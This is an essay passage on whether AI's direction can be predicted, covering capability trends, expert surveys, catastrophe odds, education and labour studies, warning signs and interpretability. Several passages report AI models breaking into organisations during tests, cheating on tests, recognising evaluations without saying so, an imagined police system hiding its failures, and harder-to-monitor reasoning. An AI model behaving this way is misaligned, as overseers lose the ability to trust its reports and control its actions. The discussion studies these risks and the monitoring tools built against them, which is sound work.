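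Trends in overall capability have broken too. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation of Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Professional researchers of AI progress had underestimated the acceleration just months earlier. METR's staff had not expected a substantial one, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

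In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up just because it began training models to reason at length, a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and then continued at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Whether progress has sped up therefore depends partly on which skills are measured.

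This disagreement matters for the *International AI Safety Report*'s three scenarios for 2030: a stall, the recent pace, or a speed-up driven by AI. If METR is right about the cause, the fastest scenario has begun, but if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has made a one-off gain and the middle scenario still fits. The results of 2026 don't exclude a stall that begins in 2028 either, because a shortage of electricity or data might not show in the curve until it starts to slow progress. A forecaster could reasonably give all three scenarios some weight.

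### Warnings from simpler skills

A company may not need to forecast everything if it can count on a warning. Many safety plans rely on precursors, simpler skills that should appear before a dangerous one. A developer might expect a model to find flaws in small programs well before it can break into a defended network. If tests find no sign of the simpler skill, the developer assumes that it is safe to train a somewhat stronger model and test again. The original safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly relied on such a buffer, according to Barnett and Thiergart, who distinguish three cases:

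- **Warning in time.** Testers find the simpler skill early enough for the developer to add safeguards before the dangerous skill appears.
- **Too small a gap.** The dangerous skill follows the simpler one so closely that it appears before the next scheduled test.
- **No warning.** Both skills appear together, or the dangerous one comes without the expected precursor, perhaps because a single improvement in the model produced both.

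If progress speeds up, a warning that would have come in time can come too late. Suppose a company tests every three months and the dangerous skill arrives five months after the simpler one. Testers will find the simpler skill within three months of its arrival, so the company has at least two months to prepare. If progress becomes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to two and a half months, and both skills can appear between tests. The company could test more often, but only if it noticed that progress had sped up. Barnett and Thiergart add that better scaffolding or further training can close the gap without more computation.

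AISI made a mistaken prediction about its hardest test network even though it had earlier models to study and had designed the network itself, which shows how easily people misjudge a gap. By Pachocki's account, OpenAI came closer to having no warning in mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when they began solving many of them after a single upgrade.

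A missed precursor does less harm when the danger is misuse. Even if the dangerous skill appears without warning, testers may find it in the finished model, and the company can then withhold it. Barnett and Thiergart are more worried about models that act on their own, because training such a model or using it inside the company might already be dangerous. Some of the July 2026 incidents involved unreleased models.

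A precursor is valuable evidence, and a company that sees one should prepare. The absence of a precursor is much less reassuring, because it helps only if people know how large the gap is between the precursor and the dangerous skill, and they have rarely seen that skill before.

### What experts expect

Experts can consider evidence that trend curves don't capture, such as unpublished results or a promising idea. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of them. In its 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those invited. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the previous year's survey, the date was 2060.

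The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The respondents evidently did not have a settled view.

This survey also covered AI's direction, which most forecasts leave out. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Many optimists evidently also saw a serious risk.

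This is some evidence, though not strong, for leaning towards benefit, and anyone who claims that nobody can lean either way has to explain why so many researchers do. However, most of the researchers invited to take the survey didn't answer, and knowing how to train a network doesn't make someone an expert on wars, labour markets or medicine. The survey also predates the models that now matter most.

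*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people with training or experience in machine learning. Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a tool people can control and another that treats it as an agent people may not be able to control. The table shows average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

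| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The least worried respondents knew the least about the arguments for worrying. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. Field concludes that safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better.

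That may help, but his survey doesn't show that ignorance causes the lack of worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the dangers. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so each side could say the other lacked relevant knowledge. The first row of the table suggests another explanation. Safety researchers were much more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI, so the two sides disagreed about the limits of those methods, not about how dangerous AGI would be.

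#### A tournament with scores

Survey respondents rarely face a penalty for being wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier contests) made predictions about AI, nuclear war and other dangers. They exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. By 2025 the institute could score the answers to the short-term questions.

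Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models went on to achieve on several benchmarks. Across all subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate.

The tournament also asked about extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Because both groups underestimated AI's progress, it would be reasonable to raise their estimates for the part of the risk that depends on capability, the $P_A$ in Bengio's formula. But the early questions provide almost no evidence about whether people would lose control of capable AI systems or manage to defend themselves.

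#### Two forecasts from DeepMind's founders

Some of the most confident recent forecasts come from people who run AI laboratories. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and has suggested testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. These forecasts contrast sharply with the doubts in the AAAI survey of March 2025.

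Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts are both about timing, so someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone could accept the same 65%. Hassabis and Legg may well be right, and they know about models that outsiders haven't seen. An early date would leave less time to prepare.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

Other people put a number on the outcome itself. Field cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such figures as a basis for policy because nobody has a sound way to arrive at one. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as an insurer counts past fires. And no theory describes AI and society well enough to calculate the odds, as a casino can for roulette from the design of the wheel. That leaves personal judgement,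 and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think putting a number on it makes it more reliable.

A good record in tournaments doesn't help much here, because scores hardly distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3% chance, and another 0.38%, to each of 20 unrelated possible disasters. If none happens, the second gets a slightly better score, but even if 3% was right, the chance of seeing no disaster was $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. With 100 possible disasters that chance would be about 5%, so seeing none would start to count against the 3% forecast, but nobody can observe 100 separate opportunities for AI to cause human extinction.

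Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that one expert's private estimate is not such a reason. This objection is fair when the expert gives only a number, but weaker when the expert explains the steps behind it, as Bengio's formula at least allows.

Defenders of these probabilities reply that governments can't avoid relying on them. A government that rejects a precaution costing 1% of the loss it would avert is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 1%, even if no minister writes a figure down. Stating the figure at least allows others to challenge it.

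The reply is right, but it establishes less than it seems to. A refusal shows only which side of 1% the government's estimate is on, and that estimate might be 0.9% or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor can also choose measures for which the probability hardly matters. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks is valuable against ordinary criminals, so a government can justify it even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero. A long halt to frontier model development would give up large benefits, so the case for it depends heavily on the probability. If the halt were worthwhile only above 1%, the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament would have supported it and the median superforecaster would have opposed it.

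## Whether knowing the limits would reveal the direction

Suppose you had a complete and correct list of what AI systems can and cannot do, including systems nobody has built yet. If step 1 of the argument from ignorance is right, AI's direction depends on what is in that list, but you couldn't work out the direction from the list alone. You would also need to know what people would do with each ability, how well it would work where they used it, and how much each good or bad result should count.

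### One skill, opposite purposes

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message or website is genuine). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found the weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million, but the larger versions remain impractical to break.

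The discovery did no harm, because no product used HAWK yet. Anthropic told the designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the finding as a sign of both AI's promise and how hard it is to make security last.

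Suppose instead that criminals found an equally serious weakness in a scheme that banks already used, and told nobody. The entry on your list would still be "can find flaws in signature schemes that experts have missed". Whether that ability prevents forgeries or enables them depends on who finds the flaw, when they find it, and whom they tell.

In October, Claude did similar work for defenders. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. The new proofs cover specific properties rather than overall safety. One, for example, shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error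 on any input up to a set size. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found, which an attacker could have used to break in.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, argues that AI could make them cheap enough to end the race to patch one flaw after another. That would favour defenders, but it would take a while, and people would have to do much of the work. Anthropic says that AI already finds bugs faster than people can sort, check and repair them. If a model finds 1,000 flaws a day, maintainers benefit if they can repair them all, but if they can repair only 100, anyone with a similar model can find the other 900. To tell who benefits, you would need to know how fast people can repair flaws as well as how capable the model is. The July 2026 incidents, in which models broke into real organisations during tests, show that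 this is a practical concern.

### The same tutor in different classrooms

A list of capabilities covers what systems could do under suitable conditions, but not how often people provide those conditions. This is one cause of the evaluation gap, the difference between test results and what happens in real use. Uneven performance is another. Bengio and colleagues note that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count the objects in a picture, so a company that tested only the hard questions would get a misleading impression.

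Schools provide some of the best evidence on the gap, because researchers can assign classes at random and then test everyone. The cleanest comparison is a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that only gave tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. Both groups used the same underlying model, so its capabilities don't explain the difference in their results.

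Three larger trials reported in 2026 also had mixed results. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Place | Participants | How students used the AI | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, eight weeks | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 in mathematics |
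| Tennessee | Grades in 18 middle schools, two years | If they chose to, during remedial practice | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
| University of Maryland | About 2,400 students of 30 instructors, one semester | If they chose to, on the course website | −0.37 in final grades, among students taking the same courses |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in about half of their lessons. The other classes didn't use Gemini, but their teachers had the same training. In those lessons, the teacher set the goal, pairs of students worked with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%.

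Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure depends on a benchmark for low- and middle-income countries, where students typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company wrote the exams. Because the other classes carried on as normal, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the new devices or the work in pairs, and Google and Fab AI themselves write that the programme "is not a technological fix".

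In Tennessee, students practised on Khan Academy, where the AI tutor Khanmigo was one click away. Oreopoulos and Low found that students gained about as much as earlier research would predict for the website without AI. Almost every student (96%) tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A better model would have made little difference to students who didn't use it. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, which reports a related experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) conclude that the value of AI tutoring depends on a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn, though the gains they found were only marginally significant.

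**Maryland.** The university randomly gave some instructors' classes a study assistant that used GPT-4o and the instructors' own materials. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that, among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those with access scored 4.12 points lower out of 100 (the −0.37 in the table). Across the whole sample, the gap was 2.88 points, which could be due to chance. About 74% of requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

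Only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever used it, so the result doesn't establish that it stopped students from thinking. If the assistant affected only those users, they would have had to lose about 28 points each on average, which is hard to believe. Having it available may have changed what other people did. According to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), students may have gone to office hours less and spent less time with instructors and classmates. With only 30 instructors, chance differences between them may also have mattered. The result is a reason for caution about handing out such tools, but it is weak evidence about what happens to a student who uses one.

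A fourth trial found the opposite in universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated business meetings. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. They may be right, but they didn't compare the instructors' tools with a ready-made one, and the instructors had chosen to take part.

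Putting teachers in charge doesn't always help, either. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in Turkey that gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant, which they used mostly to write notes, assignments and exams. Students' average achievement did not change overall, but it fell among students of teachers whose classes had been doing worse beforehand.

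These trials differ in country, age, subject and model, so we can't use them to determine which feature of a programme matters most. In every case the model could explain the material well enough to be useful, so a list of its abilities would have been little help in predicting whether exam results would rise or fall.

### What job comparisons can show

Researchers can't assign AI to half of a country's employers at random. They usually compare occupations instead, calling an occupation "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks. Studies published in 2026 gave mixed results for young workers:

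- **United States.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.
- **France.** The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number employed.
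- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

The basic calculation subtracts the change in other occupations from the change in exposed ones:

$$\text{gap} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

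where $E$ is employment in exposed occupations and $O$ is employment in the others. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. That makes it far better than looking at exposed jobs alone. But very different events can produce the same gap. In this invented example, each group starts with 100 young workers.

| What happens | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap | Total |
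|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes 10 exposed jobs | 90 | 100 | −10 | 190 |
| High interest rates remove 10 exposed jobs | 90 | 100 | −10 | 190 |
| AI leads 5 people to take other jobs instead | 95 | 105 | −10 | 200 |
| AI removes 10 jobs from each group | 90 | 90 | 0 | 180 |

The gap is the same in the first three rows, although AI destroys jobs in only one of them. The last row has the greatest loss and no gap. A comparison between occupations can therefore show that exposed jobs have fared worse than others. Researchers have to rule out other causes that harmed exposed jobs more than the rest before they can show that AI is responsible, and they need a different method to show the effect on total employment.

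The three national findings conflict less than they appear to. Hiring can fall while the number employed holds steady if fewer people leave their jobs. In Canada, the drop in jobs less exposed to AI makes a common cause such as a weak economy more plausible, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. A reasonable reading is that AI may have made it harder for some young people to start their careers, and that nobody has shown a large effect on overall employment.

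Exposure measures what AI can do. If exposure determined what happens to jobs, countries with access to the same models should see similar results in the same occupations, unless something else differs. The share of people who use AI does differ. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is an ordinary technology whose effects depend on how people adopt it.

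### Adding up gains and losses

Even if you knew every effect, you would still have to decide how much each one counts. The Sierra Leone trial is a small example, because stronger students gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for one who started one below. Someone who cares about the average would call that a success, but someone who cares mostly about students who are already behind might see little benefit and worry about the wider gap.

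With larger stakes, the choice of weights can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose that AI gives everyone alive today one extra year of healthy life, but that there is a 1% chance it kills everyone instead. Death would cost each person 40 years on average. Suppose too that later generations would have got the extra year anyway. If you count only people who are alive now, the expected result per person is

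$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 40 = +0.59 \text{ years}$$

Now suppose you also count people who would otherwise be born over the next century, say two for each person alive today, with 70 years of life each. The catastrophe would then cost $40 + 2 \times 70 = 180$ years per living person:

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 180 = -0.81 \text{ years}$$

AI is beneficial by the first calculation and harmful by the second, though both use the same facts about AI. Philosophers disagree about whether to count the loss of people who would otherwise have been born, and no test of an AI model could settle that disagreement.

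The choice of weights affects the direction only when the chance of catastrophe is between about 0.6% and 2.4%. Below that range both totals are positive, and above it both are negative. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates of extinction by AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, which lie on opposite sides of the range. With these invented stakes, the two groups would disagree about the direction whichever weights they used, so their disagreement about the facts would matter more than any disagreement about values.

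#### Why today's averages miss extreme cases

It is tempting to avoid such guesswork by averaging the effects that people have already measured. The trouble is that a rare and very large effect can determine the true average and yet be missing from almost every sample. Suppose that some use of AI does 1 unit of good in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and 20,000 units of harm in the remaining one. The true average is

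$$0.9999 \times 1 - 0.0001 \times 20{,}000 \approx -1$$

A researcher who studies 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of never seeing the bad one. The data would then show a benefit of exactly 1 every time, with no sign of risk. A larger study would help if the harm occurred in separate cases, as with a drug's side effects, but not if the loss could happen only once and to everybody.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare benefits. The average time AI saves office workers this year is very weak evidence about whether AI will help somebody cure Alzheimer's disease. Averages can also mislead when people measure the wrong thing. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes an imaginary police system trained to reduce reported crime. At first, reported crime falls and policing seems to be improving. Later, the system becomes capable enough to hide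 its failures and suppress complaints, so the figures keep improving whether or not there is less crime.

### Five areas that could go either way

Clarke and Whittlestone reviewed research on how AI might affect people for many generations, and sorted the possible effects into five areas.

| Area | How AI could help | How AI could harm | Their view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Cleaner energy, slower ageing | Pathogens that are easier to engineer | Very unclear |
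| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation, more credible disarmament agreements | Accidental escalation, nuclear forces that are easier to find | More likely harmful |
| Power and inequality | Economic growth that reduces poverty | Monopolies, or a dictatorship that lasts | Greater concentration of power a real possibility |
| Knowledge and problem solving | Early warning of epidemics, better reasoning | Mass persuasion, loss of trust in reliable sources | More reasons for concern than for optimism |
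| Values that shape the future | Less wasteful competition, moral progress | Systems with unintended aims that take control | Either possible |

The same ability often appears in both middle columns. AI surveillance could let laboratories prove to one another that nobody is making a dangerous virus, or it could help a government find its opponents. A newspaper has already used a chatbot to help readers persuade their friends to get vaccinated, and a similar chatbot could promote a harmful ideology. Faster science could be good or bad overall, depending on whether dangerous fields speed up more than protective ones, who uses the results, and whether governments can keep pace.

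Some of the verdicts depend on values as well as facts. Clarke and Whittlestone say that if AI made it possible to create conscious people inside a computer, whether that improved the world would depend partly on moral assumptions. They also point out that giving people more control over the future isn't necessarily good, because the outcome depends on whose values prevail.

Still, they didn't regard the two sides as equal, and ended the survey concerned about lasting harm. They worried about conflict because more money and attention were going into abilities that make it worse than into ones that help people cooperate. That judgement about what people choose to build is fair evidence, but they found little research on how AI could reduce inequality or improve cooperation, so the imbalance may partly reflect what researchers had chosen to study.

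Their survey predates ChatGPT and used GPT-3 as one of its main examples of an advanced system. AI has since become far more capable, which has made many of the hopes and fears more realistic. Four years of this progress have revealed much more about how large AI's effects might be than about their direction. If knowing AI's capabilities were enough to settle the direction, that progress should have brought most of these questions closer to an answer.

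### What limits would still rule out

Supporters of step 1 can reply that limits at least narrow the range of outcomes. A system that can't do something can't cause the harms or the benefits that require it. This is correct, and sometimes it would be enough to show the direction. In the example with the extra year of life, suppose researchers proved that no AI system could ever do what the catastrophe requires. The 1% would become zero, and both calculations would give a gain of one year. People with different values would agree about the direction because they had learned a limit.

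Most limits, though, would remove benefits along with harms. If Claude couldn't reason about mathematics and code, it couldn't help criminals forge signatures, but it also couldn't have found the flaw in HAWK or written proofs for 123 libraries. From such a limit you would learn that AI will affect security less, but not whether the effect will be good or bad. To learn about direction, you need limits that reduce harms much more than benefits, or the reverse. For example, if AI could never keep power stations and chip factories running without people, a permanent takeover by machines would be much less likely, while most medical research would be unaffected.

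The limit also has to cover what people and AI can do together. A model that can design a dangerous virus but can't do laboratory work is still dangerous if a trained biologist is willing to do that work. Some harms also happen because a system can't do its job. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of military software that wrongly warns of an imminent attack. Officers who trusted the warning could start a war even if the system was too weak to plan one, so a low limit is reassuring only if people know about it and act accordingly.

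Step 1 is therefore true if it means that AI's limits restrict what its direction could be, and usually false if it means that knowing the limits would reveal the direction. A defender of the argument from ignorance could reply by adding use and values to the argument, since people don't know or don't agree on those either. But the restated argument gives less support to waiting for researchers to find the limits, since their answer might not settle the question.

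The direction also depends partly on people's choices about how AI is designed and used. When Khan Academy saw that students weren't asking for help, it redesigned Khanmigo to start by itself during practice. The University of Maryland sent its findings and advice on better use to the instructors of all 40 courses that have the assistant. If exam results improve, AI's effect on those students will have changed direction without anyone discovering a new ability or limit.

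## What evidence would be needed, and how to act before it arrives

People who disagree about AI's direction can still agree beforehand on what would change their minds. An observation is useful for that only if one answer makes it likelier than the other does. Bayes' rule, written as odds, gives the size of the change for an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{threat}\mid E)}{P(\text{benefit}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{benefit})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{threat})}{P(E\mid\text{benefit})}$$

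where "threat" and "benefit" are the two possible directions. Someone who starts at even odds, and then sees something twice as likely in the beneficial case, should lower the chance of threat to one in three. Another famous theorem would hardly move that person, since optimists and pessimists both expect AI to keep proving theorems.

### Four questions that evidence could bear on

Most of the disputes so far are about what AI systems can do, what they tend to do, how society responds, and whether people can undo the harm. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

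| Question | Would favour threat | Would favour benefit | Within a few years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can systems do? | Models can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, or keep power stations and chip factories running without people | Models keep failing at those tasks under very different kinds of test, while medical research speeds up | Successes, yes. Firm upper bounds on future models, probably not |
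| What do they tend to do? | More capable models take more unsanctioned actions, or hide them better | Such actions become rare, even when models show no sign of suspecting a test | Yes for existing models, if outsiders can check |
| How does society respond? | Attackers exploit flaws faster than maintainers repair them, and companies drop safety promises under pressure | Repairs keep up, and trials in schools, clinics and offices show lasting gains | Yes for particular uses. The total will take longer |
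| Can people reverse the harm? | Hospitals stay offline for months after an attack, or nobody can shut down an escaped model | Drills and real incidents end in quick recovery | Yes for small and medium harms. No for the largest |

The fourth question matters most to anyone who is thinking of waiting, because being wrong about a harm is less serious if people can undo it. It is also the hardest to answer when the stakes are highest. A hospital can practise restoring its records from backups, but no drill can show that humanity would recover from a catastrophe it has never experienced. Even with evidence on all four questions, people would disagree about how much each gain and loss should count.

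It helps to set thresholds before the evidence arrives. Models differ greatly in how often they cheat in Gray Swan's tests, so an optimist can point to the best model and a pessimist to the worst. If both agreed now to judge by the median rate in 2028 on a specified kind of test, at least one of them would have to revise their view somewhat.

### Warning signs

In a 2020 article, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed "canaries" for AGI, meaning early warning signs. Miners used to take canaries underground because bad air made the birds collapse before it harmed people. The article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces with a critic's comments, begins by asking whether people could wake up one morning to find that a super-powerful AI had emerged. Etzioni thought they could not, because the warning signs would come first and give people ample time to design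 off-switches and agree on red lines.

The forum post *new article from oren etzioni* lists four of Etzioni's canaries. The last includes Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" refers to the door.

| Canary | Has it happened by December 2026? |
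|---|---|
| AI formulates learning problems automatically | Partly. Agents do a fair share of AI research tasks, but mostly tasks that people set |
| Fully self-driving cars | Partly. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some US cities |
| AI doctors | No. AI helps with parts of the job, such as reading scans |
| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | Yes |

Etzioni's list gave some warning, since the easiest milestone on it was reached well before the models of 2026. But it left out research mathematics, where AI has advanced most dramatically, so someone waiting for AI doctors would have missed that progress. Etzioni also thought that a machine would pass the full Turing test too late for this to serve as a warning. Chatbots now hold conversations routinely, so by his account much of the time for preparation may be gone.

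The forum post argues, more hopefully, that nobody could put self-driving cars and AI doctors into ordinary use without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not work for AGI, but reaching one of these canary milestones can be evidence of better safety methods as well as greater capability.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs:

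1. Ask a varied group of experts which milestones lie on the way to some important event.
2. Draw a map of which milestones depend on which.
3. Pick the milestones that many others depend on, especially where there is no other route.

For AI that manipulates voters, for instance, one canary is sentiment analysis, the ability to tell from a text how its writer feels. For AI that can do the mental work of an average adult, they mapped the limits that Cremer's experts had named and found three candidates. The first was the kind of abstract representation that allows variable binding, which they expected to make grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory possible. The second was flexible memory itself, because it might unlock continuous learning. The third was the ability to reason about things that a picture doesn't show, such as somebody's intentions.

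The map has been fairly accurate so far. Models can now bind variables and prove mathematical results, but they still can't learn continuously. Nobody recorded when models first bound variables, though, so we can't tell whether they could do so early enough for anyone to anticipate the proofs. And models have broken into a hardened network without continuous learning, so a company that treated its absence as a sign of safety would have been badly misled.

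Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They drew the map themselves, as an illustration, and a poor map could direct attention to the wrong research. The method assumes a delay between a canary and what follows it, but that delay may be very short, as with the precursors that developers test for. It also works only for events someone has already thought of. A good map might speed up the progress it is meant to warn of, because it shows researchers what to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone would still rather monitor too many canaries than too few, since a false alarm usually wastes only money and attention.

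### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it runs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean, which could help people discover a model's tendencies even when its behaviour in a test is misleading.

A model's chain of thought used to be an easier source of evidence, but it is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

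Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team said it was focusing more on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's researchers had also turned away from complete explanations a year earlier, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating activations into text is going better than the search for complete explanations. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

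Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how one translation tool works. It starts with two copies of the model. The first copy, $V$, describes an activation $h$ in words. The second, $R$, sees only the words and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies so that

$$R(V(h)) \approx h$$

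If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't rebuild it, so the pair has a reason to be informative.

The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases the translated activations indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested, although it had not written this, and other methods supported that interpretation. Testers can then give less weight to good behaviour in those runs. AI agents with the tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data.

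However, training rewards the two copies for rebuilding numbers, not directly for producing accurate descriptions. In principle they could develop a private code, in which the words look like an ordinary explanation but stand for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is more reassuring about typical cases than about rare and dangerous ones.

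Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, is more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same unit, or neuron. They believed this because one famous neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks neurons like this one detect pointy things. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With newer AI tools, he found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning.

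A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four points, so the improvement is too large to be luck, if the interpretations are right. Cammarata says the approach works for most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but he calls his larger thesis a working hypothesis.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete understanding of a model. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs and even more groups of three or more. Researchers can learn something useful without checking every pair, but they would need some way to rule out the dangerous combinations.

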